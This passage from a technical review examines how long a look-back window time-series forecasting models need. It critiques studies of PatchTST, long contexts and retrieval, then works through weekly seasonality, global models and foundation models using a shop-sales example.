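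To make a fairer comparison, Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the window separately for each model, data set and forecast length, choosing from 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps. They picked the settings with the lowest error on validation data, which was separate from the test data. They then averaged the test results over five runs, each starting the network from a different random seed.

The best length depended partly on whether a model combined several series. *Channel-independent* models, such as PatchTST and DLinear, forecast each series from its own past. They usually did best with long windows, and 96 steps was the best length in only 11 per cent of cases. *Channel-dependent* models use the past of all the series to forecast each one, and they did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55 per cent of cases. Those two lengths would come out best 40 per cent of the time by chance, so the tendency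 towards short windows is mild.

Abdelmalak and colleagues suggest that the other series partly replace a longer history, and that long windows across many series create more chance correlations. The number of inputs supports this, since seven series with 96 steps each give a model 672 inputs, nearly as many as one series with 720 steps. The same should apply to a weekly model that uses the sales of several related products, which would reach a given number of inputs with a much shorter window.

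The best length also varied between data sets. The hourly transformer data tended to favour about 96 steps, or four days, and the 15-minute data more than 336 steps, or three and a half days. These are similar spans of time, which suggests that the patterns in the data matter more than the number of steps. *Beyond MSE* reports somewhat different results for its own model, whose 720-step forecasts were best with a window of 192 hours on ETTh2 and 336 or more 15-minute steps on ETTm1. Majeedi and colleagues preferred 512 steps. A window length that works for one model is therefore only a starting point for another, even on the same kind of data.

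With tuned windows, PatchTST came out ahead in the dispute that Zeng and colleagues had started, but its lead was small on some data sets. Its average rank among ten model versions was 2.14, compared with 5.43 for DLinear. On ETTh1, PatchTST had an average error of 0.422 over four forecast lengths, and DLinear had 0.423. An odd result on the Weather data also worsened DLinear's rank. Its error was 0.374 for 96-step forecasts but only 0.210 for 192-step ones, which should be harder. Liu and colleagues got 0.169 from DLinear on the same 96-step task, so the tuning had probably failed.

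That failure shows a limitation of the study. Abdelmalak and colleagues allowed 20 trials for each combination of model, data set and forecast length. Those trials had to cover five windows as well as the learning rate, the number and width of layers, and other settings. Each window got only about four trials on average, so some windows may have performed best because of a lucky choice of other settings.

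### From 720 to 3,000 steps

The strongest claim against long windows comes from Ahuja, Prateek and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting*. When they increased the window from 720 to 3,000 steps, PatchTST's squared error for 96-step forecasts on ETTh1 rose by 68 per cent. A standard transformer without patches did even worse. They call this rise in error with longer windows an "inverse scaling law". The table gives their ETTh1 results for three forecast lengths.

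| Steps forecast | PatchTST, 720-step window | PatchTST, 3,000 | Standard transformer, 720 | Standard transformer, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.441 | 1.323 |
| 336 | 0.503 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.763 |
| 720 | 0.517 | 1.513 | 0.755 | 0.882 |

The longer window increased the error in every row, but by erratic amounts. PatchTST's largest increase was 193 per cent, for 720-step forecasts. The standard transformer's error rose by 200 per cent for 96-step forecasts but only 17 per cent for 720-step forecasts. With a 3,000-step window, the standard transformer was also much less accurate at 96 steps than at 720, although nearer steps should be easier to forecast. Its 96-step error of 1.323 is about the same as the 1.294 that Majeedi and colleagues report for persistence on the same task. This network had learned almost nothing useful, which looks more like a failed training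 run than a general effect of old data.

Such failures are hard to rule out because Ahuja and colleagues used one random seed and the same settings for both window lengths. They tested PatchTST only at 720 and 3,000 steps, so they could not tell where between those lengths the error begins to rise, or whether it falls first. They tested the standard transformer at one length in between, 1,440 steps, where its error was 10 per cent higher than at 720.

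In the main tests, training stopped after at most 10 passes through the data. In an appendix experiment, Ahuja and colleagues allowed 100 passes and lowered the learning rate more smoothly. PatchTST's error with 3,000 steps fell from 0.647 to 0.426, while its error with 720 steps rose slightly to 0.395. The longer window therefore increased the error by only 8 per cent under the new schedule, or 11 per cent if each window gets the schedule that suited it better. Most of the original 68 per cent increase came from the way they trained the model. They note that needing such careful tuning is itself a drawback of long windows, which is fair, but this is a much smaller claim than a scaling law.

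The longer window also reduced the number of training examples. With 60 per cent of ETTh1's 14,400 hours used for training, a 720-step window gives 7,825 pairs of input and target sequences for 96-step forecasts, while a 3,000-step window gives 5,545. Each pass through the data therefore made 29 per cent fewer updates to the model with the longer window. If the pairs are not allowed to overlap, ten fit into the training period with the shorter window and only two with the longer one.

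Ahuja and colleagues found an even larger increase on daily exchange rates, where PatchTST's error rose by 277 per cent, from 0.093 to 0.350. They attribute this to the volatility of exchange rates. But this data set has only 7,588 days, so the longer window reduced the number of training pairs by 61 per cent, from 3,737 to 1,457, and all the remaining pairs overlap one another. Scarce data could explain the larger increase just as well as volatility. Exchange rates are also close to random walks, and in Majeedi and colleagues' tests, persistence beat all the trained models on this data set.

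### Retrieving similar past segments

Ahuja and colleagues recommend retrieval instead of longer windows. They tested RAFT, which has a 720-step window but also searches past data for the five segments most similar to recent values and gives them to the network as extra inputs. Retrieval allows a model to use an episode from long ago without processing all the data in between. Cakiroglu and colleagues added a similar lookup component to a linear model.

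On ETTh1, RAFT's error was 0.379 for 96-step forecasts, compared with 0.385 for PatchTST at the same window length. A difference of 1.6 per cent from one seed is weak evidence that RAFT is more accurate. PatchTST's error on this task was 0.375 in tests by Liu and colleagues and also in tests by Abdelmalak and colleagues, who obtained 0.372 with the simpler DLinear. RAFT's advantage over PatchTST was larger for longer forecasts, with errors of 0.438 against 0.503 at 336 steps and 0.474 against 0.517 at 720. But Abdelmalak and colleagues' tuned PatchTST had an error of 0.437 at 720 steps, lower than RAFT's.

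RAFT also had fewer layers than PatchTST, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. A direct test would compare RAFT with and without its retrieved segments and change nothing else. If retrieval helps, that result weakens the argument that distant values are only noise, because the useful segments can come from far back in the record.

RAFT's speed is a more convincing advantage. It took 2.1 minutes to train, while PatchTST took 2.9 minutes with a look-back window of 720 steps and 18.3 minutes with one of 3,000. But for a weekly series with a few hundred values, training time is rarely a reason to avoid a longer window.

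### Noise, attention, shift or too little data

Ahuja and colleagues explain their results by diluted attention. Suppose one patch is useful and its score is 3 points higher than all the others. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so among N patches the useful one gets a weight of

e³ ÷ (e³ + N − 1).

If the network scores the useful patch 3 points higher than the others, that patch's weight is 0.18 with 90 patches, as in a 720-step window, but 0.05 with 375 patches, as in a 3,000-step window. The weight falls because the total is divided among more patches. Training can correct this. If the network learns to score the useful patch 4.4 points higher, its weight with 375 patches is 0.18 again.

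As evidence for dilution, Ahuja and colleagues measured the *entropy* of PatchTST's attention, on a scale where 1 means that every patch gets the same weight. It was 0.952 with 336 steps, 0.971 with 720 and 0.989 with 3,000, which is equivalent to spreading attention equally over about 35 of 42 patches, 79 of 90 and 351 of 375. (The paper instead reports that the exponential of the entropy fell from 8.3 to 0.1, which is impossible because it cannot be less than 1.) Attention did become more even, but it was already very even at 720 steps, where PatchTST forecasts well, so evenness alone is not enough to explain a large loss of accuracy.

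Dilution also cannot explain why Shi and colleagues found a best window length even for linear models, which have no attention. Training for longer removed most of the increase in error without changing the number of patches, which is further evidence against dilution as a fixed limit. Measuring the entropy again after the longer training would show whether attention had become more selective.

Distribution shift and noise are harder to test, but Liu and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence at 720 steps. The model they tested, TA-SparseMG, has one component that adjusts for drift in the average and spread within the window, and another that smooths out rapid fluctuations. Across four data sets, replacing the drift component with a standard adjustment raised the average error by at most 1.4 per cent, and removing only the smoothing raised it by at most 1.5 per cent. Neither problem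 seems to have added much error at that length, unless the rest of the model already corrected for most of it. The experiment does not rule out larger effects at 3,000 steps.

Useless old values do harm only when the model has too few training examples to learn to ignore them, as in the least-squares example. Noise and too little data are therefore largely parts of the same explanation, and experiments that vary only the window cannot separate them.

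Shi and colleagues found that the best window became longer as they added training data. At least some of the older values in their data sets were therefore informative, because if they contained nothing useful, more data would make a long window less harmful but never the best choice. This makes too little data the best-supported general reason for a limit on window length, while the training schedule explains most of the large increase at 3,000 steps.

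A simple control would separate the effect of a longer input from the effect of losing training pairs. The shop, for example, has 136 pairs with an 8-week window and 92 with a 52-week window. It could train the 8-week model twice, once on all 136 pairs and once on the 92 whose target weeks the 52-week model also uses. The difference between the two 8-week models would measure the effect of losing 44 pairs. Comparing the 52-week model with the 8-week model trained on 92 pairs would show whether the extra weeks of input help.

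## The yearly cycle in weekly data

When a series has a yearly cycle, extra history improves the forecast in steps. Adding another Christmas to the shop's record improves its forecast of Christmas sales far more than adding another March. Gerhard Svolba, writing on SAS Communities, the software company's user forum, found such steps in a well-known monthly series of airline passenger numbers. Svolba forecast the series 12 months ahead by exponential smoothing, with up to 48 months of history. The error dropped steeply each time the history reached another full year. When the software could choose from more types of model, the steps were less regular, with most of the improvement in the first 12 to 18 months of history and a slight rise in error after about two years.

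In weekly data each step takes 52 observations instead of 12, and the year does not divide evenly into weeks.

### A cycle of 52.18 weeks

An average year has 365.25 days, or 52.18 weeks. Most standard methods need a whole number of periods in a cycle, and they work best when that number is small. Hyndsight's *Forecasting weekly data* (2014) warns that exponential smoothing and ARIMA, a family of models that extends autoregression, tend to do poorly on weekly data even if the forecaster rounds the cycle to 52 weeks.

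Rounding the year to 52 weeks, or 364 days, also makes a given week of the year start about 1.25 days earlier each year. The drift adds up to a full week after five or six years, which is why some years have a 53rd week.

Holidays add larger shifts. Quantargo's *walmart sales weekly*, a sample of the data from the Walmart forecasting contest, lists the weeks that contain each holiday. The weeks run from Saturday to Friday, so it is easy to count how many days before Christmas fall in "Christmas week":

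| Year | Thanksgiving week ends | Christmas week ends | Days before Christmas in that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 26 November | 31 December | 0 |
| 2011 | 25 November | 30 December | 1 |
| 2012 | 23 November | 28 December | 3 |
| 2013 | 29 November | 27 December | 4 |

A seasonal naive forecast for Christmas week 2012 repeats the value from a week with one day of pre-Christmas shopping, although the 2012 week has three. For Thanksgiving 2013, it predicts the peak a week too early, because the holiday came 53 weeks after the previous one. Easter can move by almost five weeks. According to *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions*, the winner of the Walmart contest adjusted the data for holidays before estimating the seasonal pattern.

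### How much history a season needs

One year of data shows each season only once, so it can't separate seasonal demand from growth or chance. If the shop sold 40 more units a week in December than in the January before, any of the three could explain the difference. Sales should stay high the next January if the cause is growth and fall back if it is the season. With a second year of data, the shop can compare each week with the same week a year earlier, which removes the seasonal effect and leaves growth and chance. A third year helps to separate those two.

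The textbook chapter *Know your time series* gives the minimum history for seasonal exponential smoothing as nine quarters for quarterly data and 17 months for monthly data. Both are the length of the cycle plus five. The method has to estimate a starting level, a starting trend, three smoothing weights and one fewer seasonal level than there are periods in the cycle. That makes the cycle length plus four values, and the method needs at least one more observation than that. For weekly data with a 52-week cycle, the same count gives a minimum of 57 weeks.

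The chapter takes these figures from Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), who stress in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* that reaching the minimum does not ensure a good estimate of the season. Noisier series need more data, and Hyndman and Kostenko consider published tables of required sample sizes too simple. *Know your time series* adds that with too little data, a forecaster is much more likely to find a season that does not exist than to miss a real one. It also recommends 24 months of data for monthly seasonality, which would be about 104 weeks.

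Forecasting from a yearly pattern that doesn't exist can increase the error. In the earlier example without a yearly pattern, the shop's long-lead forecasts had an expected squared error of 400 if it predicted the average and 800 if it copied last year's value.

Svolba's second demonstration may show this cost in real data. It used 16 weekly retail series of 170 weeks each and forecast them 13 weeks ahead from seven origins, with histories of between 2 and 130 weeks. The software chose a model automatically each time. These are the median percentage errors across all series and origins:

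| Weeks of history | Median error |
|---|---|
| 2 to 35 | About 14 per cent |
| 50 and more | Higher than 14 per cent |
| 90 and more | About 12 per cent |

A shop with one year of data would therefore have done better to discard a third of it. Svolba does not explain the result, but the timing suggests a cause. A 13-week forecast covers one quarter of the year. The history begins to include the same quarter of the previous year at 40 weeks, includes all of it at 52, and begins to include the same quarter of the year before that at 92. The error rose around when the software could first copy a season from a single example, and fell around when it gained a second example.

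SAS's *Data Requirements* gives some support to this explanation. The seasonal methods in one SAS forecasting procedure can run on roughly one complete cycle, but the page warns that results may be poor without much more data than the minimum. Svolba used a different procedure, so confirming the cause would require knowing which models that procedure chose at each length.

This is a small demonstration by a software company's forum author, who says that the result does not generalise to other data. The earliest origin had only 115 weeks of data before it, so the results for the longest histories are less reliable. But the rise between one and two years is a reason for caution about relying on the 57-week minimum.

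### Four ways to model the cycle

Godahewa and colleagues list four ways to handle a yearly cycle in weekly data.

The simplest way to handle the yearly cycle is to ignore it. This is reasonable if the cycle is weak, the record is shorter than a year, or the forecast horizon is only a week or two.

A model can also use *seasonal lags*, which are sales from about 52 weeks earlier. One lag adds only one coefficient, but last year's sales reflect chance events as well as the season. The model also loses a year of training examples, as it would with a 52-week window.

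A third way is to give the model inputs that describe the time of year. *Dummy variables* are the most direct version, each equal to 1 in one week of the year and 0 in all others. A 52-week year needs 51 of them, with the last week serving as the reference. They can fit a seasonal pattern of any shape, but they cannot represent a fraction of a week, and a dummy for week 53 would equal 1 only once every five or six years.

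*Fourier terms* describe the season with smooth waves instead:

season in week t = sum over j = 1 to K of [α_j × sin(2πjt/52.18) + β_j × cos(2πjt/52.18)].

The first sine-cosine pair completes one wave a year, the second two waves, and so on. Each pair has two coefficients, so three pairs need six, compared with 51 for the dummies. The cycle length in the formula does not have to be a whole number. According to *Dynamic harmonic regression*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, the main drawback is that the seasonal pattern cannot change over time, but this is a minor problem except in long series.

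Finally, the forecaster can remove the season, forecast what is left and add the season back. The season must still be estimated, usually with dummies or Fourier terms, so this approach needs as much data as the third one. Any error in that estimate also carries into the forecast.

The shop's earlier figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose its sales follow a smooth yearly wave that peaks 30 units above the average and falls to 30 units below it, and the gaps between actual sales and that wave follow the 80 per cent rule. The shop has three years of data and forecasts at least 13 weeks ahead, so its latest sales are almost no help.

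| Method | Seasonal coefficients | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the season | 0 | About 870 |
| Copy the same week last year | 0 | 800 |
| Weekly dummies | 51 | About 530 |
| Three Fourier pairs | 6 | About 490 |
| One Fourier pair | 2 | About 460 |
| Season known exactly | 0 | 400 |

Copying last year is only slightly better than ignoring the season, even though the season is strong and perfectly regular, because last year's chance variation cancels out most of the benefit. If the shop adds only 53 per cent of last year's deviation from the average to that average, the error falls to about 610. The dummies do better still because they average three years.

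The 6 Fourier terms have a smaller advantage over the 51 dummies than you would expect from the difference in number. Estimating the average and three Fourier pairs would add only 18 to the error if each week's gap were independent of the last. It adds about 90 because good and bad weeks come in runs, and a run of good weeks looks much like part of a smooth wave.

Fourier terms also do well in the example because its season is a perfect wave. Suppose the shop instead sells 200 extra units in Christmas week and has no other season. Three pairs would fit only 27 of those units, and would wrongly add about 26 to the week on either side. Even 18 pairs would fit only about 142. A dummy variable for Christmas week would fit all 200 with one coefficient. A dummy can also move with the holiday, which is why *Weekly, daily and sub-daily data*, another section of the same online textbook, recommends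 dummies for Easter and the Chinese New Year.

That section also gives a real example of a season that needs many waves. For weekly US petrol supplies from 1991 to 2005, a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters selected 18 pairs, or 36 coefficients. Fourteen years of data can support that many, but with three years the shop would have only about four observations per coefficient.

### Knowing the season with a short window

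A model with an eight-week look-back window cannot infer the season from sales alone. If a shop sells 100 units a week for eight weeks in early autumn, and again for eight weeks in late winter, the model receives the same input and produces the same forecast both times, even though the first forecast covers the run-up to Christmas and the second the start of spring.

*Calendar inputs* let a model with a short look-back window account for the yearly cycle. Along with the eight latest weeks, the model takes the Fourier terms for the week it is forecasting. The calendar is known in advance, so this does not break the rule against using data from after the forecast origin. The model learns the seasonal pattern from its whole training history, which must still cover several years, but the short window leaves more training pairs than a long one would.

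Accounting for the season also changes how a model should treat recent sales. Suppose the shop sells 120 units in a week when 115 is normal for the time of year. Only the 5 extra units are unusual, so only they should fade at 20 per cent a week. A model that compares sales with the yearly average of 100 would treat all 20 units above that average as temporary.

Knowing the season matters more as lead time grows. The next table uses the same wave to compare a forecaster who knows the season with one who predicts from the latest week alone, using the best coefficient for each lead time.

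| Lead time (weeks) | Squared error, season unknown | Squared error, season known | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 144 | 9% |
| 4 | 478 | 333 | 30% |
| 8 | 727 | 389 | 46% |
| 13 | 849 | 399 | 53% |

The season hardly changes in a week, so last week's sales include most of its effect. Over 13 weeks, the season moves through a quarter of its cycle, and last week's sales are almost no help in predicting its effect. A forecaster who uses more than one recent week of sales could detect whether the seasonal effect is rising or falling, which would narrow the difference at short horizons.

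Influenza forecasters have tested both a year-long window and a separate seasonal input. *TDEFSI* (Wang, Chen and Marathe, 2020) trained a neural network on simulated epidemics because real records were too short. The paper compared windows of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 52 weeks for forecasts 1 to 10 weeks ahead. The 52-week window was best at every lead on all three accuracy measures. For county forecasts, its advantage was larger at longer leads.

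Wang and colleagues recommend windows that are multiples of 52 weeks, but their experiment supports only part of that advice. They tested no window longer than 52 weeks, so they could not tell whether the error would keep falling. They also ran this comparison on simulated epidemics for Virginia, with 800 seasons for training. With that much data, the usual drawbacks of a long window are small.

The network's second input is arguably more useful for short records. It consists of five values, the number of cases in the target week of each of the past five seasons. A continuous window reaching back as far would need about 260. In tests on two real seasons in Virginia and New Jersey, versions of the network with this input were more accurate overall than the version without it.

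### Results on weekly benchmarks

Godahewa and colleagues tested several of these approaches together in 2020. They combined four base models:

- *Theta*, which ignores the season and works much like simple exponential smoothing with a trend.
- *Dynamic harmonic regression*, which uses Fourier terms for a fixed season and an ARIMA model for the rest.
- *TBATS*, which also uses Fourier terms but lets the season change over time.
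- A recurrent neural network, which they trained on all the series in a data set together.

The network used Fourier terms when the observation dates were known, and otherwise a seasonal lag of about 53 weeks. A regression then assigned each model a weight, possibly zero, based on its accuracy on the last weeks of the training data. Theta was included partly for series shorter than a year, which don't contain a full yearly cycle for a seasonal model to fit.

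The table gives their mean absolute scaled errors, which are forecast errors divided by the error of a simple baseline on the training data. The baseline was persistence for the M4 and solar data and the seasonal naive forecast for the rest, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Data set | Weeks per series | Theta | TBATS | Harmonic regression | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 competition | 80 to 2,597 | 2.734 | 2.249 | 2.418 | 2.112 |
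| Household electricity | 148 | 1.206 | 1.045 | 1.068 | 1.004 |
| Wikipedia page views | 106 | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.834 | 0.606 |
| Cash withdrawals | 105 | 0.898 | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.761 |
| Road traffic | 96 | 1.122 | 1.149 | 1.023 | 1.053 |
| Solar power | 44 | 1.224 | 0.910 | 0.991 | 0.905 |

With about two years of data, modelling the yearly cycle gave mixed results. Compared with Theta, harmonic regression reduced the error by 9 per cent on road traffic and 5 per cent on cash withdrawals, but increased it by 21 per cent on page views. On the two data sets with longer series, both seasonal methods beat Theta by 11 to 18 per cent. This fits the idea that a model needs to see more than two yearly cycles to estimate the pattern well, though the methods also differ in other ways.

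The solar data are an exception. The seasonal methods did better on them with less than a year of data, which could not have included the same season from an earlier year. But all 137 series come from Alabama in the same year, so they amount to little more than one test. A smooth curve fitted to a single autumn may have happened to continue in the right direction.

The combination method became known as a baseline through its result on the weekly data from M4, a large forecasting competition held in 2018. The weekly part required 13-week forecasts of 359 series. The method had an average percentage error of 6.42, compared with 6.58 for the winner of the weekly part, which relied on commercial software and a good deal of manual work. The method would have come third on the scaled error. Godahewa and colleagues had the advantage of working after the competition, when the outcomes were already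 public.

Researchers still use these data sets, but not always in a way that tests the yearly cycle. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) includes the M4 weekly series with the seasonal period set to 1, which treats them as having no yearly cycle. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) tests the cash-withdrawal data in both weekly and daily form, with persistence scoring 1:

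| Method | Weekly data | Daily data |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0.913 | 0.455 |
| Combination of statistical models | 0.847 | 0.365 |
| TimesFM, a foundation model from Google | 0.826 | 0.340 |

Forecasting by copying the last cycle cut the error by 55 per cent in the daily data but by only 9 per cent in the weekly data. The seven-day cycle repeats about a hundred times in the daily series, while the yearly cycle repeats twice in the weekly series. TimesFM's lead over the statistical models on the weekly data was only 2.5 per cent, and may be partly due to the model having seen the data in pretraining. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) cites a finding that only about 6 per cent of 401 data sets used to test models like TimesFM had never appeared in any model's pretraining data.

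### When last year misleads

A seasonal forecast can repeat one-off events from last year as well as the seasonal pattern. *Know your time series* gives the example of a product that runs out of stock at Christmas. Recorded sales are then low in the week when demand was highest, and a seasonal model may predict low sales for the next Christmas too.

Averaging several years reduces the error but does not remove it. If the shop sold 140 units in each of two Christmas weeks and none in the third because its shelves were empty, the average is 93. Treating the third week as missing gives 140. An unrecorded promotion raises the forecast instead, because the model treats the extra sales as seasonal and predicts them again a year later.

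Growth can also make last year's figures misleading, even if the seasonal pattern has not changed. Suppose sales rose from 100 units in November to 140 in December last year, and this November they reached 150. Copying last year gives a December forecast of 140, which is below current sales. Adding last year's rise of 40 units gives 190, and applying last year's 40 per cent increase gives 210. One past December is not enough to tell whether the season adds a fixed amount or a percentage. If sales grew between two past Decembers, comparing the rises from November to December in those years can help to distinguish the two.

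The season can vary in size and timing from year to year, as it does for influenza. For such series, the spread between past years matters as much as their average, and two or three years of data are too few to estimate that spread well.

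## Models trained on many series

Three years of one product's sales contain only three Christmases, but a shop with 1,000 products has 3,000 records of Christmas sales. A global model learns from all of them with one shared set of parameters, so it can only distinguish products by their inputs. It may therefore need a longer look-back window than a local model, even if each product's sales depend only on the previous week.

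### Working out which process produced the input

Suppose half of the shop's products follow the 80 per cent rule. The other half are goods that people stock up on, such as washing powder, and their rule is reversed, so after a week 20 units above average, the shop should expect one 16 units below. Both kinds average 100 units a week, have the same shocks and have a memory of one week. A local model needs only last week's sales to reach the lowest possible expected squared error, which is 144 for either kind.

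A global model with a one-week window can't distinguish the two kinds. If last week's sales were 120, the right forecast is 116 for one kind and 84 for the other, so the best forecast without knowing the kind is their average, 100, with an expected squared error of 400. A second week of input helps. If sales rose from 110 to 120, the product is about nine times as likely to be of the first kind as the second, so the best forecast puts about 90 per cent of the weight on 116 and the rest on 84, giving 112.9. If sales rose from 90 to 120, the odds are reversed and the best forecast is 87.1. Averaged over all inputs, the second week reduces the expected squared error from 400 to about 180, and further weeks bring it closer to 144.

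Butera and colleagues show that the forecast with the lowest squared error always has this form:

forecast = sum over possible processes of (probability of the process, given the window) × (forecast for that process, given the window).

They call the first factor *generative process identification* and the second *conditional forecasting*. Conditional forecasting needs only the recent values that fall within the process memory. Identification can use any stretch of the process's data, however old, as long as the process has not changed.

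The formula also explains why a global model may need to be more complex than a local one. Each product in the example follows a linear rule, but the combined forecast is not linear, because the input determines the weights as well as the forecasts they multiply. Butera and colleagues checked this on simulated linear processes with a memory of two. Local linear models came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two, but a global linear model did not, even with a window of 300.

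### Why the window must be longer than the memory

The paper's main theorem is that, for processes with a memory of P, a global model needs a window longer than P to reach the lowest possible error. The theorem applies to one-step-ahead forecasts scored by squared error.

Butera and colleagues assume that every series follows the same kind of equation, in which the next value is a function of the last P values, plus noise. Each series has its own parameters, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Every process is stationary, and the noise is independent, with mean zero and the same variance throughout. The crucial assumption is that different processes could have produced the same last P values, and that these processes imply different forecasts.

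The proof splits the error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

expected error = noise variance + average variance of the forecasts across plausible processes.

With a window of exactly P, the last assumption makes the second part greater than zero. A shorter window may also leave out values that directly affect the next one.

The theorem follows almost immediately from its main assumption, so the formula for the extra error is more informative than the theorem. A window longer than P is necessary but may not be sufficient. In the example with two kinds of product, a little doubt remains after any finite number of weeks. The theorem also doesn't cover models that have another way to tell series apart, such as separate learned parameters for each product, which work only for products in the training data.

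How much longer the window should be depends on how much the series differ. Suppose the fraction of excess sales that carries over, φ, averages 0.6 across the shop's products. If a global model has learned how φ varies between products, its extra error is roughly

shock variance ÷ (m + W − 1), where m = 0.64 ÷ variance of φ

and W is the number of weeks in its window. What the model has learned from other products is worth m weeks of the product's own sales. If φ has a standard deviation of 0.1, m is 64 weeks, and if it has a standard deviation of 0.2, m is 16 weeks. A local model has to estimate φ from its own product's sales alone, so for local models m is zero. The table gives the extra error as a percentage of the shock variance.

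| Weeks of the product's own sales | Global model, similar products (m = 64) | Global model, varied products (m = 16) | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 14 |
| 26 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 52 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 156 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first column gives the look-back window for a global model and the training history for a local model, whose look-back window is one week in every row. A local model stores information about the product in its parameters, whereas a global model must infer it from the input at every forecast. In the varied collection, a global model would need a look-back window of about 140 weeks to match a local model trained on three years of sales.

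These figures are small because φ is the only unknown. A real product also has its own average, trend and seasonal pattern, and estimating them all would add several times as much error.

### Tests on simulated series

Butera and colleagues simulated 1,000 series in which each value depended on the previous two, with coefficients chosen randomly for each series. They then trained small recurrent neural networks, either one per series (local) or one for all the series (global). The local networks came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two, while the global network needed a far longer window to do the same.

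They then gave the global network 46 older values from the same series as a separate input. With this input, the network came close to the lowest possible error using a recent window of only two values. The older values had no direct effect on the next value, so they must have helped the network identify the process.

The local networks had a large advantage in this experiment, because each trained on 7,000 steps, which would be 134 years of weekly data. But the local linear models did almost as well when Butera and colleagues cut their training data to 300 steps, or just under six years.

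Another experiment varied how different the training series were. It used four groups of 500 series, with memories of one, two, four and six. A network trained on all four groups was less accurate than one trained only on the group being forecast when both used the same window, but it matched or beat the specialised network when given a longer one. The need for a longer window is a concern for foundation models, whose training data may cover traffic, weather, retail and many other subjects.

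### Tests on foundation models

To test whether existing foundation models use old data for identification, Butera and colleagues had Moirai 2 and Timer-XL forecast the next 24 hours of hourly traffic, electricity, temperature and sunlight data. In one version of the test, the input was an ordinary window of increasing length. In the other, it was the latest 24 hours joined to an older stretch that ended two weeks before them, and only the older stretch grew longer. On most of the data sets, accuracy improved similarly in both versions.

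The two-week gap makes it unlikely that the models relied on an unbroken run of recent values. But it also kept the older data exactly aligned with the daily and weekly cycles, so the models may simply have copied the typical shape of a day. That still counts as identification in the theory, because a forecaster who already knew the shape would not need the old data. Testing a gap that is not a whole number of days, say 300 hours, would show whether the models can learn anything else from old data.

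The same paper compares the two foundation models with versions of PatchTST trained on each data set, using series that were not in PatchTST's training data. The foundation models needed much longer windows to reach the same accuracy, even though their training data included series of the same kinds.

Butera and colleagues also built models with two networks. One condenses 720 hours of older data into 64 numbers, and the other makes the forecast from these numbers and a short recent window. With short windows, this design was often about as accurate as ordinary models with longer windows. Its main benefit is speed, because the summary can be reused for many forecasts. Speed matters little with a few hundred weekly values, but a shop could use the same design to summarise three years of sales once and then make each forecast from that summary and the latest eight weeks.

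### Longer inputs at other frequencies

In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) trained a standard transformer as a foundation model and scored it on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks with data at intervals from ten seconds to a year. Raising the context length from 2,048 to 4,096 steps hardly changed the average error, and raising it to 8,192 reduced the error by 3.5 per cent compared with 2,048. The gains were largest for series whose seasonal cycle spans many sampling intervals.

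In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) used five-minute data from Texas to forecast solar power, wind power and electricity demand a day ahead. They compared three look-back windows, the longest of which was 24 hours. The paper gives the shortest as six hours in one place and one hour in another. Moving from the shortest window to the longest reduced the error of TimesFM, which had been trained further on the Texas data, by 13 per cent for solar, 14 per cent for wind and 8 per cent for demand. The longest window covers only one daily cycle, so this test can't show whether a second or third would help.

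*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) uses daily data to forecast how much the prices of 50 shares, currencies and futures would fluctuate. The best context length depended on the model and the lead time. With one release of Tiny Time Mixers, a foundation model with fewer than a million parameters, extending the context beyond 512 days improved forecasts 5 and 22 days ahead but worsened forecasts one day ahead. This fits the earlier example of fast and slow components, in which averaging over more weeks helped only at long leads.

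The choice of release mattered more than the context length. A newer release of the same model, whose pretraining data included daily series, was more accurate with 512 days of context than the older release with any context length. The older release was pretrained for data at intervals from a minute to an hour. A shop choosing a foundation model for weekly sales should therefore check whether the model's training data included weekly series.

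Very long inputs can help when the event to be forecast is rare. In November 2026, researchers fine-tuned a foundation model on inputs of up to a million steps and used it to forecast a household's minute-by-minute electricity use through a scheduled power cut. The record contained only one earlier power cut, and an extra input marked the times of both. The model forecast the new power cut almost exactly, even when the earlier one was two million minutes (3.8 years) back. In weekly data, the same period is only about 200 values.

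### What this means for weekly data

Ten years of weekly data is about 522 values. Wen and colleagues list the context lengths of recent foundation models, including 512 steps for Moirai 2, 2,048 for TiRex, 8,192 for Chronos-2 and 16,384 for TimesFM 2.5. Since 2,048 weeks is 39 years, most of these models can take a product's entire sales record as input. Wen and colleagues found a gain from contexts longer than 2,048 steps, but nearly all weekly series are too short to benefit from it.

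A more practical concern is that the input contains few yearly cycles. From three years of data, a foundation model may identify a product's average level and week-to-week behaviour quite well, but its yearly pattern much less well.

Wen and colleagues report results by frequency for a version of their model. The scores below are errors relative to a seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better and 1 means equal error. The last column uses the continuous ranked probability score.

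| Frequency | Tasks | Error of the central forecast | Error of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 31 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Daily | 15 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Weekly | 8 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The model's skill on weekly data was 0.23 for the central forecast and 0.38 for the distribution, compared with 0.34 and 0.59 on daily data. Scores for the central forecast have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across the whole benchmark, so an average over eight tasks could easily be off by 0.07. The difference between weekly and daily data could therefore be due to chance for the central forecast, but probably not for the distribution.

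Weekly scores also depend heavily on whether the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from a year earlier or, as in some weekly benchmarks, the previous week. Both versions are easy to beat. On the cash-withdrawal data described earlier, a combination of ordinary statistical models beat both and came close to TimesFM.

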